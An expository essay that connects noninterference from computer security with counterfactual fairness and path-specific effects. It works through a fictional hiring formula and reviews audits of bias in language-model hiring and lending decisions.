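# Counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects as causal versions of noninterference

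## Noninterference, causal models and a worked example

A computer system has the property of noninterference when its secret inputs make no difference to anything an outsider can see, so the outsider learns nothing about the secrets however long they watch. The idea comes from computer security and dates from 1982.

Researchers studying automated decisions about people have since arrived at similar requirements. Lenders, insurers and employers use formulas to score applicants, and many people hold that an applicant's race or sex should not influence the score. Variables like these, whose influence on a decision someone wants to restrict, are called protected variables. Counterfactual fairness, defined in 2017, requires that the decision about a person would have been the same had the protected variable been different. Path-specific versions restrict only the influence that runs along certain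 causal paths. In the study of artificial agents, a response incentive exists when every policy that does best at the agent's task changes its decision in response to a change in some variable. A designer may want to ensure that no such incentive exists for a person's sex, for example.

Noninterference, counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects all compare what happened with what would have happened had one thing been different. For a program, we can observe the alternative by running it again with that one thing changed. We can't rerun an applicant's life, so the fairness definitions need a causal model of how the protected variable affects everything else, and any errors in that model carry over to the fairness judgment.

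### Secret inputs and visible outputs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, complained that the literature offered many security models without explaining what a security model was. They separated the policy, which states what a system must never allow, from the description of the system. They proposed writing every policy as a set of statements that one group of users, using certain commands, has no effect on what another group sees.

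To make "no effect" exact, they treated a system as a state machine. It has users, states, commands and outputs. One rule gives the next state when a given user issues a given command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and let see(w, u) be what user u sees once the machine has worked through w. Now strike out of w every command that came from the users in group G. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

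see(w, u) = see(w with G's commands struck out, u).

The users in H see exactly what they would have seen if G had never used the machine. In one of the 1982 examples, the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a file do not interfere with a certain user. Nothing that anybody does with those commands then changes what this user reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the user will always be told that it does not exist, even if someone has since created it. Military classification likewise requires that users cleared for a higher level not interfere with users at any lower level.

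Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls deleting the secret commands "purging". He suggested reading the equation as a statement about experiments, in which the outsider issues a command and looks at the output to find out whether any secret commands were issued earlier. If the system satisfies noninterference, no such experiment reveals whether they were.

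Work on programs mostly uses a slightly different comparison. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the usual method: take two executions that differ only in their confidential input, and show that an attacker cannot observe any difference between them. Write P(s, x) for what the outsider sees when the program P runs on a secret input s and a public input x. The condition is that

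P(s1, x) = P(s2, x) for every pair of secrets s1 and s2 and every x.

This two-run definition is equivalent to the 1982 definition. Two runs with the same public commands leave the same remainder when the secret commands are removed, so if each run looks to the outsider like its remainder, the two runs look alike. Conversely, the remainder is itself a run with the same public commands, so if all such runs look alike, each run looks like its remainder. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) restate the definition in the two-run form and prove that it holds exactly when the secret inputs have no causal effect on the visible outputs.

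A password checker is a simple program that violates noninterference. The stored password is the secret input, the typed guess is the public input, and the outsider sees "accepted" or "refused". If the guess is "tulip" in two runs, the program accepts when the stored password is "tulip" and refuses when it is "maple". The runs differ only in the secret input, but their outputs differ.

A password checker's response has to depend on the password. A checker that replied "attempt received" to every guess would satisfy noninterference but would be useless. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, point out that a failed login reveals very little (only that the password is not the one the attacker tried), yet an honest checker violates noninterference just as a program that prints the whole password does. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective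 on Algorithmic Fairness*, quantify the leak for a toy case with three equally likely passwords. Before any attempt, an attacker can name the right one with probability 1/3. After one attempt, the attacker either knows the password (probability 1/3) or has two candidates left and picks the right one half the time, so the chance of success rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. With a realistic number of possible passwords the gain would be tiny, but noninterference does not distinguish small violations from large ones. The same difficulty arises in decisions about people whenever some of a protected variable's influence seems acceptable.

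A program can leak a secret without copying it, so looking for copies is not enough to check for noninterference. Consider a program that sets a public variable to 0 and then, if a secret number is odd, sets the variable to 1. When the secret is even, the second instruction does not run, yet an observer who sees a 0 learns that the secret is even. What an output reveals depends on what it would have been had the secret been different. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible runs of a program, not of any single run.

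### When the inputs already carry the secret

Teuber and Beckert apply noninterference to decisions about people by treating the protected variable as the secret input, the applicant's other details as the public input and the decision as the visible output. They leave the two-run condition unchanged. The difficulty is that the public input can reveal the protected variable. Goguen and Meseguer expressly left aside breaches in which someone infers forbidden information, logically or statistically, from information they are allowed to have. That exclusion is reasonable for an operating system, but it leaves out most of the problem for decisions about people, because an applicant's work history is partly a product of how others have treated someone of that race or sex. Teuber and Beckert begin by assuming that the protected variable is statistically independent of everything else the program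 reads, an assumption they call strong, if not too strong, for questions of fairness.

Two simple criteria serve as points of comparison throughout the fairness literature, and Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define both:

- Unawareness: the decision procedure does not explicitly use the protected variable.
- Demographic parity: the decision has the same distribution in every group, so that Pr(decision = d | A = 0) = Pr(decision = d | A = 1) for every possible decision d, where A is the protected variable.

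Unawareness restricts which inputs the formula uses, and demographic parity compares outcome rates across groups. Neither addresses whether this particular applicant would have fared differently as a member of the other group. That question requires an account of what else about the applicant would have been different.

### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

Kusner and colleagues take their account of causal models from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model has a set of observable variables, a set of background variables that no observable variable causes, and an equation for each observable variable that determines its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to each variable it affects, and the definition normally requires the graph to be free of loops. The descendants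 of a variable are the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. For example, do(A = 0) sets A to 0 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Intervening on A can therefore change only A and its descendants, because the equations for all other variables receive the same inputs as before.

Setting A = 0 by intervention is different from looking at people who happen to have A = 0. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, give the standard explanation. If a third variable C influences both A and the outcome, comparing people with different values of A mixes C's influence with A's. Intervening on A removes the arrow from C to A, leaving only A's effect.

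A counterfactual goes further, because it concerns one particular case about which something is already known. Kusner and colleagues set out Pearl's three steps:

1. Abduction: use what is known about the case to infer its background variables.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else from the changed equations and the inferred background variables.

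A small model from the same paper shows why the first step matters. An applicant gets a job if they are qualified and either the employer is unprejudiced or the applicant is not in the group the employer is prejudiced against. Qualification and prejudice are the background variables. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all applicants are qualified, half of all employers are prejudiced, and the two are independent. In the disfavoured group, a quarter are qualified and meet an unprejudiced employer, so they are hired and the other three quarters are not. Another quarter are qualified but meet a prejudiced employer. The chance that an unemployed member of the group is qualified is therefore 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. If we change that person's group, keep the inferred probabilities for the background variables and recompute, the probability that they would have had a job is 1/3.

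If we intervened to put the whole population in the favoured group, half would have jobs, because half are qualified. The counterfactual figure for this person is lower because they are unemployed, which is some evidence that they are not qualified.

In that model the evidence gives only a probability distribution over the background variables. When the noise is simply added in an equation, one observation determines it exactly. Let X = A + U, where U is the background variable. If a person has A = 1 and X = 5, then U = 4, and had A been 0, X would have been 4. Kusner and colleagues use this equation to warn against finding a second person with A = 0 and the same X = 5 and treating the pair as two versions of one person. The second person has U = 5, so comparing the two mixes a difference in group with a difference in the underlying trait. Kusner and colleagues also applied the additive idea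 to survey data on law students. They predicted each student's earlier grades and entrance score from race and sex alone, subtracted the predictions from the actual figures, and treated each remainder as a background term for that student.

All of this depends on having the equations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying them is a strong assumption, and one can do the arithmetic of the three steps just as easily with the wrong equations.

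### One applicant

A fictional hiring case, with invented numbers, illustrates most of the disagreements. A firm scores applicants for a specialist post. The protected variable, A, is the applicant's group, 0 or 1. M is a rating from an earlier employer, and L measures the applicant's specialist experience. The background variables e_M and e_L cover everything about the rating and the experience that the model leaves out.

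| Variable | Equation | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A | 1 |
| Earlier employer's rating | M = 10 - 4A + e_M | 8 |
| Specialist experience | L = 5 - 2A + 0.5M + e_L | 9 |
| Score | M + 2L - 3A | 23 |

Because the noise is additive, abduction only requires subtraction. The rating equation gives 8 = 10 - 4 + e_M, so e_M = 2, which means the earlier employer rated this applicant two points above what the model predicts for a member of group 1. The experience equation gives 9 = 5 - 2 + 4 + e_L, so e_L is also 2. The score is 8 + 18 - 3 = 23. Both noise values stay fixed when we ask how the same applicant would have scored under a change to A.

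The score is a program with three inputs, A, M and L, and one could test it for noninterference without knowing anything about the world. The equations for M and L describe that world. Their layout is simplified from a linear model that Chiappa and Gillam use. That model has an additional observed variable that feeds into the rest, and its last equation is for an outcome that a system must learn to predict, whereas the firm's scoring formula is fixed in advance.

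Suppose that the earlier employer marked down members of group 1 for no good reason, so the effect of A on M is unfair. Suppose also that members of group 1 more often choose general posts over specialist ones, and that people accept the resulting effect of A on L because it reflects the applicants' own choices. Finally, suppose that the firm has no good excuse for the 3 points its formula deducts for group membership itself. These moral judgments don't follow from the equations, and people may dispute them. For example, if members of group 1 avoid specialist posts because they expect hostility there, it is much less convincing to call this their own choice.

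With the verdicts in place, A reaches the score by four routes:

- directly, through the formula's own deduction (unfair);
- through the rating M (unfair);
- through the choices that affect L (acceptable);
- through M and then L, because a better rating leads to more specialist experience (unfair, since it begins with the employer's biased marking).

The last of these makes L awkward to use. The step from rating to experience is fair in itself, and Chiappa and Gillam describe such links as containing unfairness only because of the unfair link before them. So the applicant's 9 for experience is lower by 2 because of choices that everyone accepts, and by another 2 (half of the 4 points the employer took off) because of treatment that nobody accepts. Dropping L would discard legitimate information, but using it unadjusted would carry over the employer's bias.

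The positions differ on which changes to A must leave the score unchanged. A security analyst would change only the A that the formula reads and hold M at 8 and L at 9. One could instead change A in the world and let the rating and the experience follow, or change A only along the unfair paths and leave its effect on the applicant's choices as it is. For this applicant the three changes lead to three different scores, and a formula that passes one test can fail another. For example, if the firm dropped its 3-point deduction, the formula would pass the first test, but the earlier employer's 4 points would still count against the applicant.

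## Testing the program alone

In an interface test, we change the protected input to the program, hold every other input fixed, and compare the outputs. If we change only the A that the firm's formula reads, from 1 to 0, the applicant's score rises from 23 to 8 + 18 = 26. The formula fails the test by 3 points, which is its deduction for group membership.

Drawing the boundary at the program's inputs has several advantages. The test doesn't require agreement about society, so two people who disagree about why members of group 1 have less specialist experience will still both get 26 when they run the formula. The firm wrote the formula and can change it, but it cannot change how an earlier employer marked people. An analyst who has the code can sometimes prove the result for every possible input.

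An interface test can also reveal unfairness that a comparison of outcome rates would miss. Teuber and Beckert describe a lending program that approves only small loans for one sex and only large loans for the other. If applicants of both sexes ask for small and large amounts equally often, the approval rates are identical, so the program satisfies demographic parity. But if we change an applicant's sex and keep the amount the same, the decision always changes.

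### Interference as a causal effect

The proof by Tschantz and colleagues that noninterference amounts to the absence of a causal effect covers systems that behave partly at random, so it compares distributions of outputs. Write Q(h, l) for the distribution of what the outsider sees when the system receives a sequence of secret inputs h and a sequence of public inputs l. The system has probabilistic noninterference if

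Q(h1, l) = Q(h2, l) for all secret sequences h1 and h2 and every public sequence l.

If the equality fails for even one choice of h1, h2 and l, the system has probabilistic interference.

The definition of causation here is adapted from Pearl's. X has an effect on Y given Z = z if, for some values x1 and x2, the distribution of Y under do(X = x1, Z = z) differs from its distribution under do(X = x2, Z = z). Because the intervention fixes Z as well as X, it removes any influence X normally has on Y through Z.

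The next step is to turn the system into a structural causal model. At each moment the model has a state, inputs and outputs, with these equations:

- The next state depends on the current state and the current inputs, according to the machine's own transition rule.
- The outputs depend on the state.
- The next inputs depend on how the users behave, which is a background variable, and on all the earlier outputs, since people react to what they have seen.

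An intervention that fixes both input sequences removes the equations for the inputs, so the outputs depend only on the machine's own rules and not on the users' behaviour. The distribution of visible outputs under do(secret inputs = h, public inputs = l) is therefore Q(h, l), and the definition of a causal effect becomes the definition of interference. It follows that a system has probabilistic interference if and only if, for some fixed sequence of public inputs, the secret inputs have a causal effect on the visible outputs.

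The equations for the inputs would describe how applicants came to have their ratings and experience. The intervention discards those equations, so the theorem applies to a lender's or an employer's software without any assumptions about how applicants came to have those inputs. For the firm's formula, do(A = 1, M = 8, L = 9) gives a score of 23 and do(A = 0, M = 8, L = 9) gives 26, so A affects the score when the other inputs are fixed.

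### Systems that nobody can restart

With a copy of a deterministic program that always starts from the same state, one pair of runs is enough to prove interference. Tschantz and colleagues studied a harder case, Google's use of information about visitors to choose advertisements. An outsider has no access to the code, controls only some of the inputs and cannot return the system to an earlier state. They prove that under these conditions no method can establish with certainty either that interference is present or that it is absent.

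A record of searches and advertisements cannot by itself establish whether a system has interference, even if it includes every input and output, because the analyst sees only one history of the system and cannot rerun it with different searches. If a method reports interference from a record, it will also wrongly report interference for a system that shows those same advertisements in that order whatever anybody types. If the method reports noninterference, it will wrongly clear a system that produces the same record but would have shown something else if the first search had been different. This second result requires at least two possible secret inputs and two possible visible outputs, because otherwise there could be no interference to miss.

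A mouse either gets a drug or doesn't, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same mouse. Scientists usually get around this by dividing many mice at random. If the treated ones die while the others live, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Tschantz and colleagues did the same with web browsers. They started ten fresh browsers at once and randomly picked five to visit websites about cars while the other five idled. Each of the ten then collected up to 50 text advertisements from a page of the *Times of India*. The researchers ran this experiment 20 times.

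The analysis used a permutation test, which starts from a measure of how much the two groups differ. One such measure was the number of car-related advertisements in the first group minus the number in the second. Ten browsers can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. If visiting the car sites made no difference, the actual split should not stand out among the 252. The p-value is the proportion of splits that give a difference at least as large as the actual one, so its smallest possible value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The p-value was below the usual cutoff of 0.05 in 18 of the 20 runs.

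Permutation tests do not require the browsers to be independent, and these browsers were not. In one trial, browsers running alone saw 37 different advertisements in total, while those running alongside seven others saw 25. The more familiar chi-squared test, which assumes independence, gave a significant result in all 20 runs. But it also gave 12 significant results when Tschantz and colleagues compared two groups that had both idled, while each permutation test gave one.

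Experiments like this can provide evidence of interference but cannot establish noninterference, because a null result may only mean that the analyst measured the wrong thing. On the same 20 sets of data, a cruder measure (whether each browser saw any car advertisement) gave no significant results. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that demonstrating noninterference would require a theory of how the system works and a proof within that theory.

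### Google and its advertisers

The theorem requires fixed public inputs, and an outsider who studies Google cannot fix them, because they include what advertisers send to Google. Suppose Google passes a visitor's secret to an advertiser, the advertiser responds by sending Google something different, such as a higher bid, and Google then shows the visitor a different advertisement. Google and the advertiser together interfere, but Google alone does not, because the secret makes no difference to the advertisement as long as the advertiser's messages stay the same.

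Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat Google and its advertisers as one composite system. The advertisers' messages become internal to it, so the experimenter no longer has to control them. But a positive result then does not show that Google itself used the secret in choosing what to display.

Employers can now create the same situation by having one language model summarise résumés and another make decisions from the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of résumés with systematically varied names. The factual content stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied subtly with the name, mostly at the extremes. An auditor who changed the name in the second model's input but kept the summary fixed would miss any influence the name had through the summary's wording.

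### The German wage tax

An analyst with access to the code may be able to prove that an input doesn't affect the result. The German government publishes a Java program that calculates the wage tax employers have to deduct from salaries. It has about 1,500 lines and 35 inputs, including a code for the employee's religion, which it needs because it also calculates church tax. The program reuses many of its intermediate variables, so a programming mistake could let religion affect the wage tax. Nobody could rule this out by trying every combination of inputs, since 21 of the inputs can be any integer.

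Teuber and Beckert analysed the versions for 2015 to 2023 with Joana, a tool that traces how information can flow through Java code. The fully automated analysis showed that religion does not influence the wage tax in any of them. The program has to read the religion code, so unawareness would be the wrong requirement here. Noninterference allows a program to read a protected variable as long as the output in question does not depend on it.

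Even with the proof, religious groups could pay different average wage taxes if their incomes differ. Few people would object, because a wage tax is supposed to depend on income. The interface test works well for the wage tax largely because people accept the program's other inputs as a proper basis for the decision.

### Swapping names in prompts

Teuber and Beckert left machine-learning systems for future work. Researchers who study language models mostly rely on testing, usually by changing only the name on an application. Economists have done the same for years with fictitious résumés sent to employers.

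In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Gao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 1.6 points that economists measured among large American employers. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

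An average gap of zero is a much weaker property than noninterference, which a single changed decision violates. Among the models from 2024 onwards, the number of pairs in which the two candidates got different answers ranged from 547 to 3,643. Those changes can cancel out in the average. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found the same cancellation in lending. They gave a version of Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, which is no meaningful difference, but 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name. They also found that the model still encoded race internally, and that amplifying this information could change decisions. Their audit is therefore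 evidence of equal treatment on average for the prompts they used, but only weak evidence of how the model would behave after someone modified it.

A decision may change when the name changes for reasons other than racial bias. Switching between two names from the same group might also tip a borderline case, and a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, measured the variation between answers to the same prompt by submitting identical prompts repeatedly. Their study covered 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage, with each case appearing under six names that signalled different combinations of race and sex. In an earlier draft, they compared the spread among the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.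 But with normally distributed noise, the spread among six random draws is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, even if names have no effect.

They now use a permutation test that shuffles the names within each case. It detected a small effect in four of the hiring comparisons, and names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four. Morla and colleagues also point out that a name swap is not the counterfactual of Kusner and colleagues, because it changes a cue that the model reads but does not represent how the person would have differed if their race had been different.

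Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran the largest of the recent tests to compare ways of asking the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, they sent 40,726 requests to five current models, again in hiring, lending and triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The hiring ratings leaned slightly towards Black names, by 0.047 on a five-point scale, the same direction Gao and colleagues found. For the rankings, the lack of a significant result is more informative in hiring than in lending or triage. Vohra and Ravikiran could exclude a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black names in hiring, but their data could not reliably detect penalties below 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage.

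Their results show how easily the design of an audit can affect its verdict:

- When the four applications in a group were identical apart from names that signalled different races, the models always ranked them equally. Asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. With applications of varying quality, this fell to 2%. The equal rankings may simply reflect the identical content, since the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.
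- The first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic one.
- In a follow-up with reworded instructions, the schedule happened to give Black names weaker applications. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points, which shrank to 0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications.

In the last of these, the researchers failed to hold the other inputs fixed even though they were trying to. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit's result applies only to the interface and wording tested. A firm that changes its prompt therefore needs a new audit, which puts it in a much weaker position than the German tax authorities.

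### A formula that passes

Suppose the firm accepts the result of the interface test and drops its 3-point deduction. The new score is M + 2L. Since the formula no longer includes A, it satisfies noninterference for every possible input, and we can prove this without statistics or special tools. The applicant now scores 26, whichever group the firm enters.

But if the applicant had been in group 0 from the start, with the same background variables, then under the model their earlier rating would have been 10 + 2 = 12, their specialist experience 5 + 6 + 2 = 13, and their score 12 + 26 = 38.

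| Formula | Actual score | A changed at the input only | A changed in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| M + 2L - 3A | 23 | 26 | 38 |
| M + 2L | 26 | 26 | 38 |

The repaired formula passes the test, but the applicant is still 12 points behind. Some of those points come from choices that people accept as the applicant's own, and the rest come from the earlier employer's biased marking. If the firm doubled the weight on the earlier rating, making the score 2M + 2L, the gap would grow to 16 points (34 against 50) and the formula would still satisfy noninterference.

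This is the main weakness of testing the program alone, and it matters most when the other inputs themselves result from unfair treatment. A defender can reasonably reply that the earlier employer should answer for the biased rating, but that doesn't help an applicant whose earlier employer nobody audits, and the firm still chooses to rely on the rating. Teuber and Beckert worry that software engineers will run an information-flow tool and put a fairness "seal" on a product without understanding or publishing the assumptions behind the proof. They recommend publishing every such result with its assumptions and limits.

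The applicant's case has the same structure as the case of Google and its advertisers. The firm's formula satisfies noninterference on its own, but the earlier employer and the formula together do not. To test them together, we would have to include the equations for ratings and experience in the system being tested. Counterfactual fairness does this by joining the program to a model of the world.

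## Forbidding every influence: counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness for a predictor, meaning any formula or trained model that turns information about a person into a prediction or a decision. Let A be the protected variable and X everything else we observe about the person. Write D(a') for the decision the person would have received under do(A = a'), after we recompute everything that A causes. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

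Pr(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = Pr(D(a') = d | X = x, A = a)

for every decision d and every value a' that A can take.

The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides. It describes the actual person, including their actual group, and determines what we infer about their background variables. Only the intervention differs, so the equation compares two versions of one person. The definition doesn't require accuracy, so a formula that gave everyone the same score would satisfy it.

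Both of the hiring firm's formulas fail. The applicant scored 23 with the original formula and 26 with the repaired one, but would have scored 38 with either in group 0. We can see why by substituting the equations for the rating and the experience into the repaired formula:

M + 2L = 30 - 12A + 2e_M + 2e_L.

Membership of group 1 lowers every applicant's score by 12 points, whatever their background values. Without the 12A term, the applicant would score 30 + 4 + 4 = 38 in either group. The firm can't see e_M and e_L, but M + 2L + 12A gives the same number.

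This new formula reads the applicant's group and adds 12 points for group 1, so it fails the interface test. If we changed only the A that it reads, the applicant's score would drop to 26. Four of the 12 points make up for group 1's tendency to choose general posts. People in the example accept this tendency as the applicants' own choice, but counterfactual fairness makes no exception for accepted influences.

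### Variables that the protected variable does not affect

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to build the predictor only from variables that A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of non-descendants of A. Intervening on A changes only A and its descendants, so for any given person a non-descendant has the same value under do(A = a) and do(A = a'), and so does any function of non-descendants. Background variables are non-descendants, so a score built from e_M and e_L is counterfactually fair.

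A predictor can also be counterfactually fair without meeting this condition. For example, M + 2L + 12A uses A and two of its descendants, M and L, but their effects cancel. Kusner and colleagues say that such cancellation will not happen in general.

The lemma can also permit things that look wrong. If the list of protected variables includes an applicant's race but not the mother's, a formula may use the mother's race, because the applicant's race does not cause it. Kusner and colleagues blame the list, which they think should normally include the causes of every variable on it.

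Sorting variables into descendants and non-descendants takes causal knowledge. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the type of car a person buys. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the car affects salary will treat the car as a non-descendant of race and use it to predict salary. Race then influences the prediction through the car.

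Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, use the same distinction to check a classifier with formal rules. In one example, a classifier gives a married man with a PhD and an income of 65,000 a 60% chance of a loan. To find out what would have happened had he been divorced, they keep his sex, test score and degree. They drop his income and work experience, which marital status affects in their graph, and run the classifier on what is left. The result is again 60%, so the classifier passes the test for this man. The method needs a causal graph but no equations. However, it doesn't quite show what would have happened, because a real lender would see whatever income the man would have had if divorced.

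### Learning from the background variables

Race and sex may affect almost everything an employer or a university knows about a person, so avoiding their descendants can leave very little to work with. Kusner and colleagues therefore look for useful information in the background variables. Their algorithm, FairLearning, starts from training data and a causal model that somebody has already specified:

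1. For each person in the data, infer the distribution of the background variables from that person's A and X, and draw several samples from it.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, one for each sample.
3. Train a model to predict the outcome, using only the sampled background variables and any observed non-descendants of A as inputs.
4. For a new person, infer the background variables in the same way and report the average prediction.

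The protected variable and its descendants serve only as evidence about the background variables.

How much the algorithm can use depends on how much the modeller is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Level 1:** use only observed non-descendants of A. This requires knowing roughly which variables come before which, but in many problems there are few or no such variables.
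- **Level 2:** postulate hidden background variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed ones without fully determining them. The data then give a probability distribution over the hidden variables.
- **Level 3:** postulate equations that determine every variable exactly, for example by adding a noise term to each. The data then fix each person's noise terms, as they did for the applicant. This extracts the most information and needs the strongest assumptions.

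At Level 2, the averaging in step 4 can make a decision counterfactually unfair. The lemma covers functions of the background variables themselves, but the user receives an average over the values those variables might take. In the earlier model, prejudiced employers reject qualified members of one group. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least one half. An unemployed member of the disfavoured group has an estimated chance of 1/3, so the lender refuses. In the favoured group, the same person would have had a job if qualified and no job if not, so the estimate would have been 1 or 0. There is thus a 1/3 chance that the lender would have approved. The decision is not counterfactually fair, because the lender's estimate depends on group even though being qualified does not in this model. The problem disappears when the data determine the background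 variables exactly.

### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues illustrated the method with survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, entrance test score and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex biased every observed score, which ruled out Level 1. For Level 2 they assumed that a hidden variable, knowledge, affects both scores and the first-year grades. For Level 3 they used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict.

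They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest, using the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a prediction error.

| Model | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Both scores | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Remainders of the scores | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The Level 2 model's error is about 6% higher than the full model's. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of accuracy on the law school data, with mean squared errors of 0.758 for an ordinary linear model and about 0.83 for three counterfactually fair ones. The square roots of these errors are 0.87 and 0.91. In the paper's fitted causal model, changing a student's race shifted the ordinary model's prediction by 0.723 on average, not much less than its typical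 error.

The 2017 experiment shows how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair if the causal model is right, but it offers no independent evidence that the predictions are fair. To check the two ordinary models, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data, and generated scores for students with their actual race and sex and with race or sex changed. The full model's predictions shifted for every change except a change of sex. The unaware model showed a similar pattern but was closer to fair. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted model gave men and women nearly the same weights: 0.93 and 1.06 for earlier grades, and 1.1 for both on the entrance test.

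Kusner and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their method was bound to do well in a world built from their own assumptions. They answered that researchers normally assess causal methods this way, and that they wanted to see how the methods behave with limited data. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of an algorithm, but it gives a law school no reason to believe in the hidden variable called knowledge. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), which uses the same data and infers a similar hidden variable, warns that if the inferred ability still carries traces of race, bias may persist even when the statistics look right.

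### Noninterference with the world included

Computing a counterfactual resembles testing for noninterference, since both change one thing while holding other inputs fixed. Teuber and Beckert prove a theorem that formalizes this resemblance for programs that make yes-or-no decisions.

They treat the causal model as a program in its own right, because its equations compute every other variable once the background values are given. Let P be the decision program and b a full set of background values for one person. The joined program J(a, b) sets A to a, uses the causal model to compute the person's other details from a and b, and then runs P on the results. P is counterfactually fair under that causal model if and only if

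J(a1, b) = J(a2, b) for all a1 and a2 and every b that can occur.

This is the two-run definition of noninterference, with the protected variable as the secret input and the background variables as the public input. Nobody can observe the background variables, so "public" here means only that the comparison holds them fixed.

Suppose the hiring firm interviews everyone who scores at least 30 on M + 2L, and the applicant's background values are both 2. With A = 1, the joined program computes a score of 26 and returns no, while with A = 0 it computes 38 and returns yes. The firm's program satisfies noninterference on its own, but the joined program violates it. This is the same interface test applied to a larger program, whose inputs are the applicant's group and background variables.

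One half of the theorem is easy, because if changing A never changes the output of the joined program, the two sides of the fairness definition must be equal. The other half needs more care because the definition compares probabilities. Many sets of background values may fit the same observed details, and changing the group might turn some of these cases from yes to no and others from no to yes, leaving the overall probability of a yes unchanged.

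This cannot happen when P is deterministic and reads only A and X. Everyone with the same group and the same details then gets the same actual decision. Suppose it is no. The actual-world side of the equation then puts all its probability on no, and the other side can match it only if every set of background values that fits these details also leads to no after the change of group. Equal distributions therefore mean equal decisions in every case. This argument works for any number of possible decisions. Teuber and Beckert state their theorem for two because they derive it from a measure that they define for yes-or-no programs.

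Other papers reach the same point in different ways. Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed the definition in 2017, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that when the predictor is a fixed function of A and X, the actual prediction takes a single value with probability 1. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes the 2017 wording as ambiguous between a claim about individuals and a claim about probabilities, but proves that the two are equivalent. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) gives a version of the condition for pairs, each made up of a person's actual and counterfactual details.

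In practice, an analyst can check counterfactual fairness with existing security tools once someone has written the causal model as code. The resulting proof covers every case the model allows, but any mistake in the model's equations carries over to the proof. Teuber and Beckert have since withdrawn another of their lemmas, on programs that may discriminate only along approved categories, after Marco Favier found a counterexample. They say the causal results are unaffected.

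### Decisions that involve chance

The argument fails when the program makes random choices. Suppose a lender flips a fair coin for each applicant, approving members of group 0 on heads and members of group 1 on tails. Every applicant would have a one-half probability of approval in either group, so the lender satisfies counterfactual fairness. But for any particular flip, changing the applicant's group reverses the decision.

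Whether this lender satisfies noninterference depends on whether we treat the coin flip as part of the program or as an input. If it is part of the program, the output has the same distribution for both groups, so the program satisfies probabilistic noninterference. If it is an input that we hold fixed, the program violates noninterference whichever way the coin lands. Teuber and Beckert allow for the second treatment, since they point out that one can make a randomised program deterministic by enlarging its unprotected input.

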